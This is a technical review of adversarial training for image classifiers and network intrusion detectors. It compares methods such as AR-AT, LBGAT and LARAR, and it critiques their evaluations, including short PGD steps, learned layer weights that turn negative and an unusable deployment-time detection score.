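Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep activations on a common scale. For each hidden unit, such a layer computes

$$\hat h = a\,\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the unit's mean and standard deviation over the current batch, and $a$ and $b$ are a scale and an offset that the network learns. After training, the layer uses running averages of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so that the verdict on one input doesn't depend on which others arrive with it.

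Suppose a unit has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean inputs, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on altered ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87. After normalisation, the clean values have a mean of −0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.53, and the altered values have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 1.07. Both groups should have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

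Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, noticed the problem on ImageNet. A network they trained on both clean and adversarial images had 20.9% accuracy under a targeted PGD attack with 2,000 steps. Leaving out the clean images raised this to 39.2%. When they kept the clean images but gave each kind of image its own batch normalisation layers, accuracy was 38.3%. The separate layers came from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), which used adversarial images to raise accuracy on clean ones.

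A network with separate normalisation layers for clean and altered inputs needs a rule for choosing between them, because nobody knows in advance whether an input has been tampered with. After training, Waseda and colleagues use the layers for altered inputs on everything. Their ResNet-18 then had 87.9% accuracy on clean inputs and 52.1% under 20-step PGD. With the layers for clean inputs, and every other weight unchanged, those accuracies were 92.8% and 2.0%.

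### Adding the repairs one at a time

The third repair is a predictor, a small two-layer network $q$ that takes the altered features and tries to reproduce the clean ones. The attack changes at every training step, so the altered features fluctuate, and the idea is that the predictor absorbs some of this movement before it reaches the classifier's weights. With all three repairs the loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_c(x), y\big) + \lambda\, D\big(q(z'),\, \mathrm{sg}(z_c)\big)$$

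where the subscript $c$ marks a pass through the normalisation layers for clean inputs. The distance is the cosine distance. The table shows what each repair did for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
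| Stop-gradient and separate normalisation | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |
| Both, with predictor | 87.23% | 49.30% | 0.52 |

Removing the gradient conflict with a stop-gradient alone slightly reduced both accuracy and robustness. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient weakens the penalty, which lets the features of clean and adversarial inputs drift apart and aggravates the normalisation problem. The stop-gradient helped only when clean and adversarial inputs had separate normalisation layers. Separate normalisation also helped on its own, although it left the gradients almost unrelated. The cosine similarity between the gradients is therefore a poor guide to which version will be more accurate.

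They repeated the first four versions with a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, and with both networks on CIFAR-100. In these three cases, nearly all the extra robustness came from separate normalisation, and most of the extra clean accuracy came from then adding the stop-gradient. For the larger network on CIFAR-100, separate normalisation raised robust accuracy from 20.7% to 24.3% and clean accuracy by only one point. Adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy from 62.7% to 67.9% and hardly changed robustness.

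The predictor's contribution is less certain. The second ablation, the source of the 0.52 cosine, gives a clean accuracy of 86.29% for what appears to be the same version, almost a point lower than the first. That would cut the predictor's gain in clean accuracy from 1.7 points to 0.8. In the same ablation, adding the predictor to a network with separate normalisation but no stop-gradient slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

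### How AR-AT compares

The full method also penalises several layers, each with its own predictor, and sets $\alpha$ to the previous epoch's clean accuracy and $\beta$ to $1-\alpha$. At 80% accuracy, the altered inputs get a weight of 0.8 and the clean ones 0.2. Waseda and colleagues compared the full method with standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and LBGAT, which trains the network to imitate a second, non-robust network. The last column is the average cosine similarity between the penultimate features of clean and altered images. All results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

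| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.77% | 42.42% | 0.9423 |
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% | 0.9693 |
| MART | 82.15% | 47.83% | 0.9390 |
| LBGAT | 85.00% | 48.85% | 0.9236 |
| Plain feature penalty | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.9985 |
| AR-AT | 87.82% | 49.02% | 0.9450 |

The plain penalty produced the most similar features of any method, but its network was less robust than four of the other five. A similarity of 0.9985 corresponds to an angle of about 3 degrees, and 0.9450 to about 19 degrees. Whether an attack succeeds depends on how that angle compares with the angles between classes, so if all the features are squeezed together, a 3-degree shift can be enough to cross a class boundary. In a two-dimensional map of the clean features, Waseda and colleagues found the classes less clearly separated under the plain penalty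 than under AR-AT.

AR-AT leads LBGAT by 2.8 points in clean accuracy, which is more than the variation between runs, but its 0.17-point lead in robustness is within that variation. Its lead over standard adversarial training is harder to judge because that baseline looks weak. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (Wang and Liu, 2025) reports 82.92% clean and 46.74% robust accuracy for the same type of network under standard adversarial training, almost exactly what Waseda and colleagues got by adding the unrepaired penalty. The training schedules differed, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it raises the possibility that the penalty added nothing.

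With WideResNet-34-10, AR-AT was less robust than LBGAT and TRADES but had higher clean accuracy. It reached 90.9% clean and 50.8% robust accuracy, against 88.2% and 52.6% for LBGAT and 84.3% and 51.8% for TRADES. Raising the training perturbation budget from 8 to 9 on the 0–255 scale lowered AR-AT's clean accuracy to 89.8% and raised its robust accuracy to 52.6%. LBGAT reached 88.3% and 52.5% in another run, so AR-AT still had higher clean accuracy when the two were about equally robust. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, MART was the most robust method at 26.0%, against 23.4% for AR-AT, but MART's clean accuracy was 13 points lower than AR-AT's.

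Training took 15% longer per batch than standard adversarial training. TRADES took 51% longer, because its attack also needs the network's output for the clean image.

The choice of layers mattered mainly for clean accuracy. Robust accuracy in this table is under 20-step PGD.

| Layers in the penalty | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, PGD | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
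| Penultimate layer only | 86.3% | 51.8% | 88.9% | 52.5% |
| Ends of the last two stages | 87.4% | 52.3% | 89.0% | 50.7% |
| Every block in the last stage | 87.2% | 52.3% | 89.5% | 51.8% |
| Every activation layer in the last stage | 87.9% | 52.1% | 90.8% | 52.7% |

A stage is a group of blocks that work at the same image resolution. Penalising the penultimate layer, the usual choice, gave clean accuracy one to two points lower than penalising the whole last stage. The penalty weight mattered less. For ResNet-18, raising it from 10 to 120 lowered clean accuracy from 87.9% to 86.5% and PGD accuracy from 51.5% to 50.2%.

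### Networks without batch normalisation

Waseda and colleagues warn that their method may not apply directly to networks without batch normalisation, such as the many transformers that use layer normalisation. Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation within each input, so there are no shared statistics to separate. But a second set of batch normalisation layers also adds a second set of scales and offsets, and the improvement could come from those.

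*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the two explanations separately. They trained ResNet-18 on clean and altered CIFAR-10 images without a consistency penalty. For networks with two sets of parts, these results use the set for altered inputs.

| Means and deviations | Scales and offsets | Clean, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 |
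|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | 88.1% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Separate | Separate | 82.8% | 46.2% | 23.1% |
| Shared | Separate | 81.9% | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Separate | Shared | 85.5% | 43.0% | 10.6% |

At the smaller budget, either change prevents the collapse, but at the larger one, the separate scales and offsets account for nearly all of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues also found that clean and altered images have similar statistics when both use the same scales and offsets, and that random noise of the same size shifts those statistics about as much as an attack does. They argue that the problem comes from training one network for two tasks, accurate classification and robust classification, and not from two incompatible kinds of data. *Generalist++* (2025) extends this idea by giving each task its own learner.

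In another of their experiments, at the larger budget, adding a KL penalty between the two outputs raised the fully shared network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.5% to 23.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy by 25 points. A penalty can therefore prevent the collapse on its own. This may be why the plain feature penalty of Waseda and colleagues reached 46.5% with shared layers, and why separate normalisation then added only 1.5 points.

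The best evidence for transformers comes from *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022). On ImageNet, networks with layer normalisation, which doesn't use batch statistics, also lost their robustness when they learned from clean and altered images together. Separate scales and offsets for each kind of image restored it. In a vision transformer, separate class tokens were enough. A class token is an extra input vector, with 768 of the network's 86 million parameters. The network then had 83.6% clean accuracy with one token and 49.9% robust accuracy with the other. A developer could probably adapt AR-AT to a transformer in this way, but Rebuffi and colleagues didn't use a feature penalty, and achieving both accuracies requires knowing which token to use.

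*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) drops the batch normalisation layers altogether. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, this preserves clean accuracy but makes the network less robust to stronger attacks.

Separate normalisation needs extra care in a malware detector. Image researchers alter pictures of every class, but a security developer may alter only malicious files. The layers for altered inputs would receive only malware during training but mostly benign files afterwards, so the developer would have to send unaltered benign files through them during training as well.

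### Learning from a clean teacher

Taking the clean features from a different network also keeps altered inputs from corrupting them. This is a form of distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher.

*Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training* (2020) introduces LBGAT, in which a teacher learns from clean images. The student has no cross-entropy loss and is instead trained to match its logits on adversarial images to the teacher's logits on the clean originals. Because both models train at the same time, the teacher can learn a decision boundary that the student is able to follow.

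Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, match internal features instead. Their method, ARREST, trains a network on clean images and freezes a copy as the teacher. The original network, now the student, continues training on altered images, with a penalty on the distance between its features for the altered image and the teacher's features for the clean one. If the student's features for a clean image have drifted too far from the teacher's, ARREST replaces the attack on that image with random noise. Loosening the limit on drift increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ARREST reached 86.6% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy, which is less robust than LBGAT or AR-AT.

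Suzuki and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to a mismatch between the distributions of clean and altered images, which pulls a network trained from scratch away from good clean features. Waseda and colleagues think that a teacher works because its separate weights and normalisation layers have the same effect as combining a stop-gradient with separate normalisation. To test this, they added both repairs to TRADES, together with a cross-entropy on the altered images. Clean accuracy rose from 81.3% to 85.6%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 48.5%. LBGAT reached a similar 85.5% and 49.3% in the same comparison. Clean accuracy was 82.1% without the stop-gradient and 80.9% without separate normalisation.

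That supports their account of clean accuracy, but not the claim that the repairs also make the network more robust, because the version without separate normalisation had the highest robust accuracy, 49.9%.

### Conflict between clean and adversarial losses

In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) find a different conflict, between the gradient of the classification loss on clean images, $g_c$, and that on altered images, $g_a$. This conflict would exist without any consistency penalty, so a stop-gradient inside a penalty can't remove it. They prove an upper bound on the conflict that grows with the square of the perturbation budget.

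Their remedy adds just enough of the clean gradient $g_c$ to the adversarial gradient $g_a$ to give the result a chosen cosine, such as 0.8, with the clean gradient. For gradients of equal length, the update is $g_a + 1.33\,g_c$ when they are at right angles and $g_a + 1.65\,g_c$ when their cosine is −0.5, so the clean loss gets more weight as the conflict worsens. When the cosine is already above 0.8, the update uses the clean gradient alone.

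Xue and colleagues report that, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6% and accuracy under PGD rose from 47.0% to 74.4%. Under AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, accuracy rose from 40.0% to 63.0%. The two attacks are so similar that the 11-point gap between the higher figures is a reason to doubt the PGD results. For the ordinary network, quadrupling the budget lowered accuracy to 38.8% under PGD but to 15.9% under AutoPGD, so the PGD test was too weak.

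Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the clean gradient. For each batch they compute three gradients: one on clean images, one on altered images, and one on altered images after a small harmful change to the network's weights. They take a tiny trial step along each gradient, measure how far it moves the altered images from the decision boundary, and undo it. They then choose the combination of gradients that should help most. The combination's three coefficients must sum to 1, but any can be negative, and a radius $R$ limits how extreme they can be. The clean gradient's coefficient soon became negative for almost every batch.

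On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-4 network, the mildest setting ($R = 0.8$) gave 83.75% clean accuracy and 51.25% accuracy under AutoAttack. The underlying method, which uses only the third gradient, had 82.62% and 51.07%. At $R = 1.2$, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 2.75 points higher than with that method, but clean accuracy fell to 79.8% and AutoAttack accuracy to 50.0%. On CIFAR-100, the mildest setting raised clean accuracy by 3.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.75.

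The two results conflict less than they appear to. Xue and colleagues deliberately prioritise clean accuracy, while Ye and colleagues choose each step for its effect on altered images. The gradients for altered images already contain much of the clean gradient's contribution, so even when the clean gradient had a negative coefficient, the full update usually still had a positive component along it. Ye and colleagues' tests are more convincing, but their gains on CIFAR-10 are small.

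### Whether too much consistency does harm

Wang and Liu question the goal that all consistency penalties share. In a network trained with standard adversarial training, they found that attacks changed the logits less on images where the attack succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training had already made the network too consistent on the hard images, teaching it to ignore changes that could have helped it place the decision boundary.

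A simpler explanation for the measurement is that an image already close to the boundary needs only a small change to cross it. Successful attacks could therefore involve smaller changes even if the network hadn't learned too much consistency.

Their method, robust perception training, asks the logits to change in proportion to the perturbation. With $z$ now standing for the logits and $\tilde z$ for those of an input partway through the attack, at a fraction $\alpha$ of the full change, the extra loss is the squared difference between two rates of change:

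$$\left\| \frac{\tilde z - z}{\alpha} - \frac{z' - \tilde z}{1-\alpha} \right\|^2$$

The loss penalises a sudden drop in a logit but not a steady decline. Suppose an attack lowers a logit from 4 to 1. If the halfway input gives 2.5, both rates are −3 and the loss is zero. If it gives 3.8, the rates are −0.4 and −5.6 and the loss is 27.

But the loss is also zero if the logits don't change at all, so it doesn't penalise the excessive consistency that Wang and Liu blame. It also doesn't penalise a linear detector, whose score always changes in proportion to the input, even if an attacker can easily fool it. The protection has to come from the ordinary loss on altered inputs. Any benefit from the extra term is therefore evidence that smoothness helps, not that consistency harms.

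*Robust Alignment*, which shares two authors with that work, gives a related diagnosis. The supporting experiment isolated training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could make it misclassify. Weakening the attack on these borderline images during training barely changed robust accuracy but did affect clean accuracy, whereas weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. *Robust Alignment* concludes that full-strength attacks on borderline images complicate the decision boundary for no benefit, and that a network's internal features should be free to change as long as its prediction stays the same.

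Its training method reduces the attack on borderline images and adds a new penalty. It makes two variants of each image, for example by cropping it differently, and attacks both. The penalty applies when the network's prediction for a blend of the two attacked variants differs from the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked ones. If the two variants and their attacks were identical, this would be an ordinary output penalty. The method therefore still requires consistency, but only in predictions, not in features.

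Both studies used the same baselines, again training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and averaging results over three runs. Consistency-AT, an earlier method, matches predictions for two attacked variants of an image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| With robust perception | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| Robust alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |

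The gains over adversarial training are real but small, and Consistency-AT achieves most of them without relaxing the consistency requirement. Robust perception did not help every method. Adding it to MART lowered clean accuracy from 77.9% to 75.4% and raised robust accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The results of Waseda and colleagues fit the idea of excessive consistency in one respect, since their repairs raised both kinds of accuracy while making the features less alike. But they blame the direction in which the penalty pulls, and they still train the altered features to match the clean ones as closely as possible.

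## Intrusion detectors trained with a feature penalty

Two studies have added feature-consistency penalties to network intrusion detectors. Heydari and Nyarko (2025) introduced the detector ADV_NN in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) extended it into LARAR (layer-wise adversarial robustness using adaptive regularization) in a paper with the same main title.

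Both studies used UNSW-NB15, a collection of 2.5 million flow records. UNSW, an Australian university, generated the traffic in a laboratory by mixing normal activity with nine types of attack. It also published two smaller files, with 175,341 records for training and 82,332 for testing. Both studies standardised the input features, so with a budget of 0.1 each feature can change by up to a tenth of a standard deviation.

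### ADV_NN's loss and training schedule

ADV_NN is a small network with 42 input features and two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units. Its loss has four parts:

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \lambda_a\,\|g-g'\|^2 + \lambda_s\,\|z-z'\|^2$$

The third part is a gradient-alignment loss, where $g$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the input features at the clean flow and $g'$ is the same gradient at the altered flow. The last part, which Heydari and Nyarko call feature smoothing, is a plain feature-consistency penalty on the second hidden layer. The final detector uses $\lambda_a = 1$ and $\lambda_s = 0.5$.

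In the one-weight network from the discussion of gradient conflict, the weight is 2 and an attack lowers a malicious input from 1 to 0.6. The gradient is −0.24 at the clean input and −0.46 at the altered one, so the alignment loss is about 0.05. Reducing this loss makes the cross-entropy rise at a steadier rate between the two points.

The alignment loss limits only the difference between two gradients, although Heydari and Nyarko argue that it limits the size of the gradient. If both gradients were −5, the loss would be zero even though a small change to the input would raise the cross-entropy steeply. Wang and Liu's robust perception loss has the same weakness.

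The training attack grows stronger over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), so that the network meets weak attacks first:

$$\varepsilon_t = 0.2 \times \frac{t}{20}$$

The perturbation budget rises from 0.01 in the first epoch to 0.10 in the tenth and 0.20 in the last. However, Heydari and Nyarko list PGD settings of ten steps of 0.01 from the original flow, which can't change a feature by more than 0.10. Unless training used larger steps, the perturbations stopped growing halfway through training.

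Training took 18.4 seconds, only 60% longer than for the standard network. Ten PGD steps per batch should require several times as much computation, so the training attack may have been weaker still.

The table compares ADV_NN with the other detectors in the study. A random forest classifies each input by combining the votes of many decision trees.

| Detector | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.15 | FGSM, ε = 0.15 |
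|---|---|---|---|
| ADV_NN | 86.04% | 83.70% | 80.49% |
| Random forest | 95.18% | 49.80% | 71.57% |
| Transformer | 93.02% | 61.97% | 61.35% |
| Standard network | 78.56% | 46.50% | 49.78% |

ADV_NN's results under PGD are identical at budgets of 0.10 and 0.15 because the attack's steps are too short to take it past 0.10. FGSM uses the full 0.15 and does more damage. The 83.70% robust accuracy therefore applies only to a budget of 0.10, and at 0.15 the detector's robust accuracy is at most 80.49%. Rajhans and Khawarey's PGD test had the same fault.

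ADV_NN kept 85.12% accuracy under a transfer attack, but one passage in the paper gives that attack only half the stated budget.

None of these tests checks whether the altered flows could occur in real traffic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) found that 74% to 93% of altered flows in another traffic dataset broke arithmetic relations between their features, and that detectors that resisted them did not necessarily catch unfamiliar attacks.

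### How much the penalties contribute

Heydari and Nyarko tried four values of $\lambda_a$ and three of $\lambda_s$, and published results for four of the twelve combinations.

| Gradient alignment, λₐ | Feature smoothing, λₛ | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.35% | 82.25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 86.55% | 84.07% |
| 1 | 1 | 86.13% | 83.91% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 85.81% | 83.02% |

The best pair of weights adds 1.2 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points under attack compared with no penalties. Even these gains are uncertain, because two runs of the same method can differ by a sizable part of the apparent benefit. The main results for ADV_NN use the same weights as the second row but are 0.5 points lower on clean flows and 0.4 points lower under PGD. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so Heydari and Nyarko may have picked the best row on the test flows, in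 which case its lead is partly due to chance.

They describe the first row as the standard neural network, but it can't be the standard network in their main results, which had 78.56% clean accuracy and only 46.50% under the same attack. An earlier study by the same pair, *Evaluating Network Intrusion Detection Models for Enterprise Security* (2025), also found that an undefended network's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%. The first row's network was most likely trained on altered flows, with the rising budget, and lacked only the two penalties.

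On that reading, adversarial training accounts for about 36 of the 38 points of robust accuracy that separate the standard network from the best row, and the penalties account for fewer than two. No published row uses only one penalty, so feature smoothing might have produced all of that smaller gain, none of it, or even a small loss that gradient alignment offset.

The 36 points may also overstate the benefit of adversarial training, because the standard network looks like a weak baseline. Its accuracy drops to 49% when each feature changes by a hundredth of a standard deviation. The earlier study reported almost the same figure, 50%, for a very different attack that used 150 steps and set budgets as a share of each feature's full range. Nasir and colleagues got 94.23% clean accuracy from an undefended network on the same dataset, 16 points more than the standard network here.

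### Estimating ADV_NN's false alarms

On clean flows, ADV_NN had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.98, which means a miss rate of 2%. Heydari and Nyarko don't report a false-positive rate, but it follows from these two figures and the share of attacks in the test set, $\pi$:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\text{recall}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

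The estimate assumes that the two smaller UNSW files were pooled and that both figures refer to the attack class. According to the class counts in *A hybrid machine learning method for increasing the performance*, the pooled files contain 164,673 records of one class and 93,000 of the other. Its table labels the larger class as normal traffic, but this looks like a mistake, because ADV_NN's accuracy, precision and recall are only consistent with each other if about 63% of the test flows are attacks, and the larger class makes up 64% of the records.

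Out of 1,000 flows, 639 are attacks and 361 are normal. ADV_NN detects 626 attacks and misses 13. At a precision of 0.83, it raises about 754 alarms, of which 128 are false, so the false-positive rate is about 35%. Rounding in the published figures could change this rate by a percentage point or two.

The random forest's precision and recall were both 0.96, with 26 missed attacks and 26 false alarms. ADV_NN missed half as many attacks but raised about five times as many false alarms, which would be a serious burden on a real network, where nearly all traffic is normal. The forest would probably also do better at matching thresholds, because its AUC was 0.99 and ADV_NN's was 0.90.

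The penalties don't seem to cause the false alarms, since clean accuracy was slightly lower without them. But this is an inference from accuracy alone, because the tuning table doesn't include precision or recall.

### LARAR's layer scores

Nasir and colleagues wanted to know which layers an attack disturbs most. For each hidden layer $l$ they compute a layer vulnerability score, averaged over a batch of $B$ flows:

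$$s_l = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{\|h_l(x'_i)-h_l(x_i)\|}{\|h_l(x_i)\|+10^{-8}}$$

Here $h_l$ is the layer's vector of internal features, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. For a single flow, the score is the square root of the relative change described earlier, so an attack that changes the features from (3, 4) to (4, 3) gives a score of 0.28.

Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, had already used nearly the same score, although Nasir and colleagues don't cite them. Khalooei and colleagues scored every layer of a trained network, selected those with scores unusually far above the average, and retrained with a fixed-weight penalty on each. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-19 network, this raised accuracy under FGSM from 72.2% to 73.4% at a budget of 0.03, with almost no change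 in clean accuracy. The improvement of 8.52 they report for this network is the sum over five budgets, an average gain of 1.7 points. They didn't report this network's accuracy under PGD.

LARAR penalises every hidden layer and learns the layer weights $w_l$ during training. Its full loss is

$$\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big)\Big] + 0.2\,L_{\text{aux}} + \|g-g'\|^2 + 0.5\,\|z-z'\|^2 + 0.3\sum_l w_l s_l$$

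$L_{\text{aux}}$ is the cross-entropy of small extra classifiers, one on each hidden layer, which receive only the clean flows. The next two terms come from ADV_NN. Nasir and colleagues write the 0.3 as $\beta$. Their network has the same two hidden layers as ADV_NN, plus batch normalisation. They compared it with an undefended network and their own version of ADV_NN, using FGSM and PGD with a budget of 0.3.

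| Detector | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.23% | 12.47% | 8.92% | 15.34% |
| Their ADV_NN | 94.88% | 27.00% | 28.70% | 38.29% |
| LARAR | 95.01% | 31.45% | 33.18% | 42.51% |

LARAR raised accuracy under PGD by 4.5 points without losing clean accuracy, but the resulting 33.18% is very poor for a two-class task, in which random guessing would score 50%. Nasir and colleagues' 82,332 records match the size of UNSW's test file, in which 55% of flows are attacks, so labelling every flow an attack would score 55%, with or without an attacker. A classifier can do worse than chance because PGD pushes each flow towards the wrong class.

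The true robust accuracy is also lower than the figures in the PGD column. PGD again took ten steps of 0.01, this time from a random point within the budget, and FGSM reduced the accuracy of both hardened detectors more than PGD did.

Their ADV_NN is nine points more accurate than the original on clean flows and 55 points less accurate under PGD. The larger budget explains some of the drop, but PGD's steps are too short to make much use of it. Batch normalisation and the smaller training set may also have contributed. Nasir and colleagues pass both clean and altered flows through the same normalisation layers and mention no stop-gradient, so their detector could have both of the faults that Waseda and colleagues tried to repair in image classifiers. Neither study of intrusion detectors tests those repairs.

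Nasir and colleagues tested LARAR's parts separately. Adding only the learned layer penalty to ADV_NN raised PGD accuracy from 28.70% to 30.87%, and adding only the extra classifiers raised it to 29.98%. They give one figure for each, with no measure of how much results vary between runs. Their tables also contain at least one error. LARAR's clean F1 score (0.9503) is higher than both its precision (0.9502) and its recall (0.9501), although F1 always lies between the two. The tables are therefore a poor basis for estimating LARAR's false-positive rate.

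### Why the learned weights turned negative

Both layer weights started at 1 and ended training at −19.286 for the first layer and −19.122 for the second. Nasir and colleagues interpret this as stronger pressure on the more vulnerable layer. The loss formula implies the opposite, and the explanation that follows is not theirs.

Training adjusts $w_l$ to reduce the loss, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_l$ is $0.3\,s_l$. The layer score $s_l$ can't be negative and is positive whenever the attack changes the layer, so training lowers the weight in those cases and never raises it.

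The size of the fall depends mainly on the optimiser. Nasir and colleagues used Adam, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. When a gradient keeps the same sign and roughly the same size, each step is therefore close to the learning rate, here 0.001, no matter how small the gradient is. With 65,865 training flows in batches of 64, 20 epochs take about 20,600 steps. At 0.001 per step, the weights should fall by about 20.6, from 1 to −19.6, which is within 0.5 of both reported values. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate would have lowered them by less than 1.

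This arithmetic also suggests that the weights crossed zero after about 1,000 steps, before the end of the first epoch. From then on, the layer term rewarded the network for letting clean and altered features diverge. At a weight of −19.1, raising a layer's score by 0.01 changes the loss by

$$0.3\times(-19.1)\times 0.01 = -0.057$$

By the last epoch, the layer term contributed about −1.4 to the total loss. For comparison, a classifier that gives every flow a 50% probability of being an attack has a cross-entropy of 0.69.

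Nasir and colleagues take the gap of 0.164 between the two weights as evidence that training identified the more vulnerable layer. But Adam largely cancels out differences in the scores' size. It takes slightly shorter steps when a gradient is shrinking or erratic, and the second layer's score fell more (from 0.1715 to 0.1140) than the first layer's (from 0.1562 to 0.1247). This difference is enough to explain a gap of less than 1%.

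The scores could fall despite the reward because other terms in the loss counteract it. Suppose, for illustration, that the clean features in the second layer have a length of 10. Raising that layer's score from 0.114 to 0.124 then increases the distance between clean and altered features from 1.14 to 1.24. This adds 0.119 to the feature-smoothing penalty, about twice the reward of 0.057. The cross-entropy on altered flows also discourages changes that alter the verdict. Finally, the score is the ratio of the distance to the length of the clean features, so it falls if those features grow longer while the distance stays the same.

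The 2.2-point gain from the learned layer penalty is therefore hard to interpret. It could come from random variation, from some side effect of the reward, or from the first epoch, when the weights were still positive. Training the same network several times with the weights fixed at 1, and again with them fixed at 0, would help separate these possibilities.

### Learning the weights safely

The same problem arises in multi-task learning, where a network minimises a weighted sum of several losses. *A Generalized Multi-Task Learning Approach to Stereo DSM Filtering in Urban Areas* (2020), which concerns elevation maps, notes that learning the weights by minimising the same sum pushes them towards minus infinity. Keeping the weights positive isn't enough, because, as *Learning Interpretable Microscopic Features of Tumor by Multi-task Adversarial CNNs* (2020) points out, weights learned directly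 quickly go to zero and switch off the losses. Keeping the sum of the weights constant doesn't help either, because training would then move all the weight to the layer with the lowest score.

*Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) introduced a common remedy. Applied to LARAR's layer scores, it would replace each weight with $1/(2\sigma_l^2)$ and add a logarithm:

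$$\sum_l\left(\frac{s_l}{2\sigma_l^2}+\log\sigma_l\right)$$

Training can still reduce the weight by increasing $\sigma_l$, but this now raises the second term. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the logarithm removes the incentive to increase $\sigma_l$ indefinitely. The method is still used, for example in *Adaptive Self-Supervised Surface-Related Multiple Suppression* (2026), a paper on processing seismic data.

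It would keep LARAR's weights positive but wouldn't do what Nasir and colleagues wanted. For a given score, the sum is smallest when $\sigma_l^2 = s_l$, so the weight settles at $1/(2s_l)$. LARAR's final scores would give a weight of 4.0 to the first layer and 4.4 to the second, so the less vulnerable second layer would get the larger weight.

A simpler way to favour vulnerable layers is to compute the weights from the scores and apply a stop-gradient to them:

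$$w_l = \mathrm{sg}\left(\frac{2\,s_l}{s_1+s_2}\right)$$

The final scores would give weights of 1.04 and 0.96. These are so close that, in a network this small, a developer could skip the adaptive weights and use validation data to choose a single fixed penalty weight.

### The missing clean copy

Nasir and colleagues also propose using the layer scores to catch altered flows after deployment. They would raise an alarm when a flow's score in any layer exceeds a threshold based on clean validation data. The threshold is either the mean score plus 2.5 standard deviations or 1.2 times the highest score, whichever is larger.

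The score compares an altered flow with its clean original. The developer has both during training, because the altered flow is made from the original, but a deployed detector receives only one flow. If an attacker altered that flow, only the attacker could have the original. Setting the threshold on clean validation flows has the same problem, because they have no altered copies to compare with. Comparing each flow with itself gives a score of zero, and therefore a threshold of zero.

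The operator could run PGD on each incoming flow and compare the flow with the result, but this would take many extra passes through the network. The comparison would measure how sensitive the network is around the flow, but it would not show whether someone has already altered it. Nasir and colleagues report no detection rate or false-positive rate for their proposal.

They do report that the extra classifiers classified 20% to 30% of flows before the last layer, which cut the average classification time from 0.8 to 0.6 milliseconds. These classifiers can work in deployment because they need only the incoming flow. Khalooei and colleagues' use of the score also avoids the problem because they choose layers during development, when both versions are available.

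### A smaller network with no defence

The choice of network can matter more than the penalties. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, another traffic dataset. The paper's preferred detector has one hidden layer, uses 30 of the 123 input features and has no adversarial training. Attacks with a budget of 0.5 succeeded against it less than 30% of the time. The same attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against adversarially trained networks with four hidden layers and more than 60% of the time against those with five, all using the full 123 features. The small network's F1 score on clean traffic was still 0.995.

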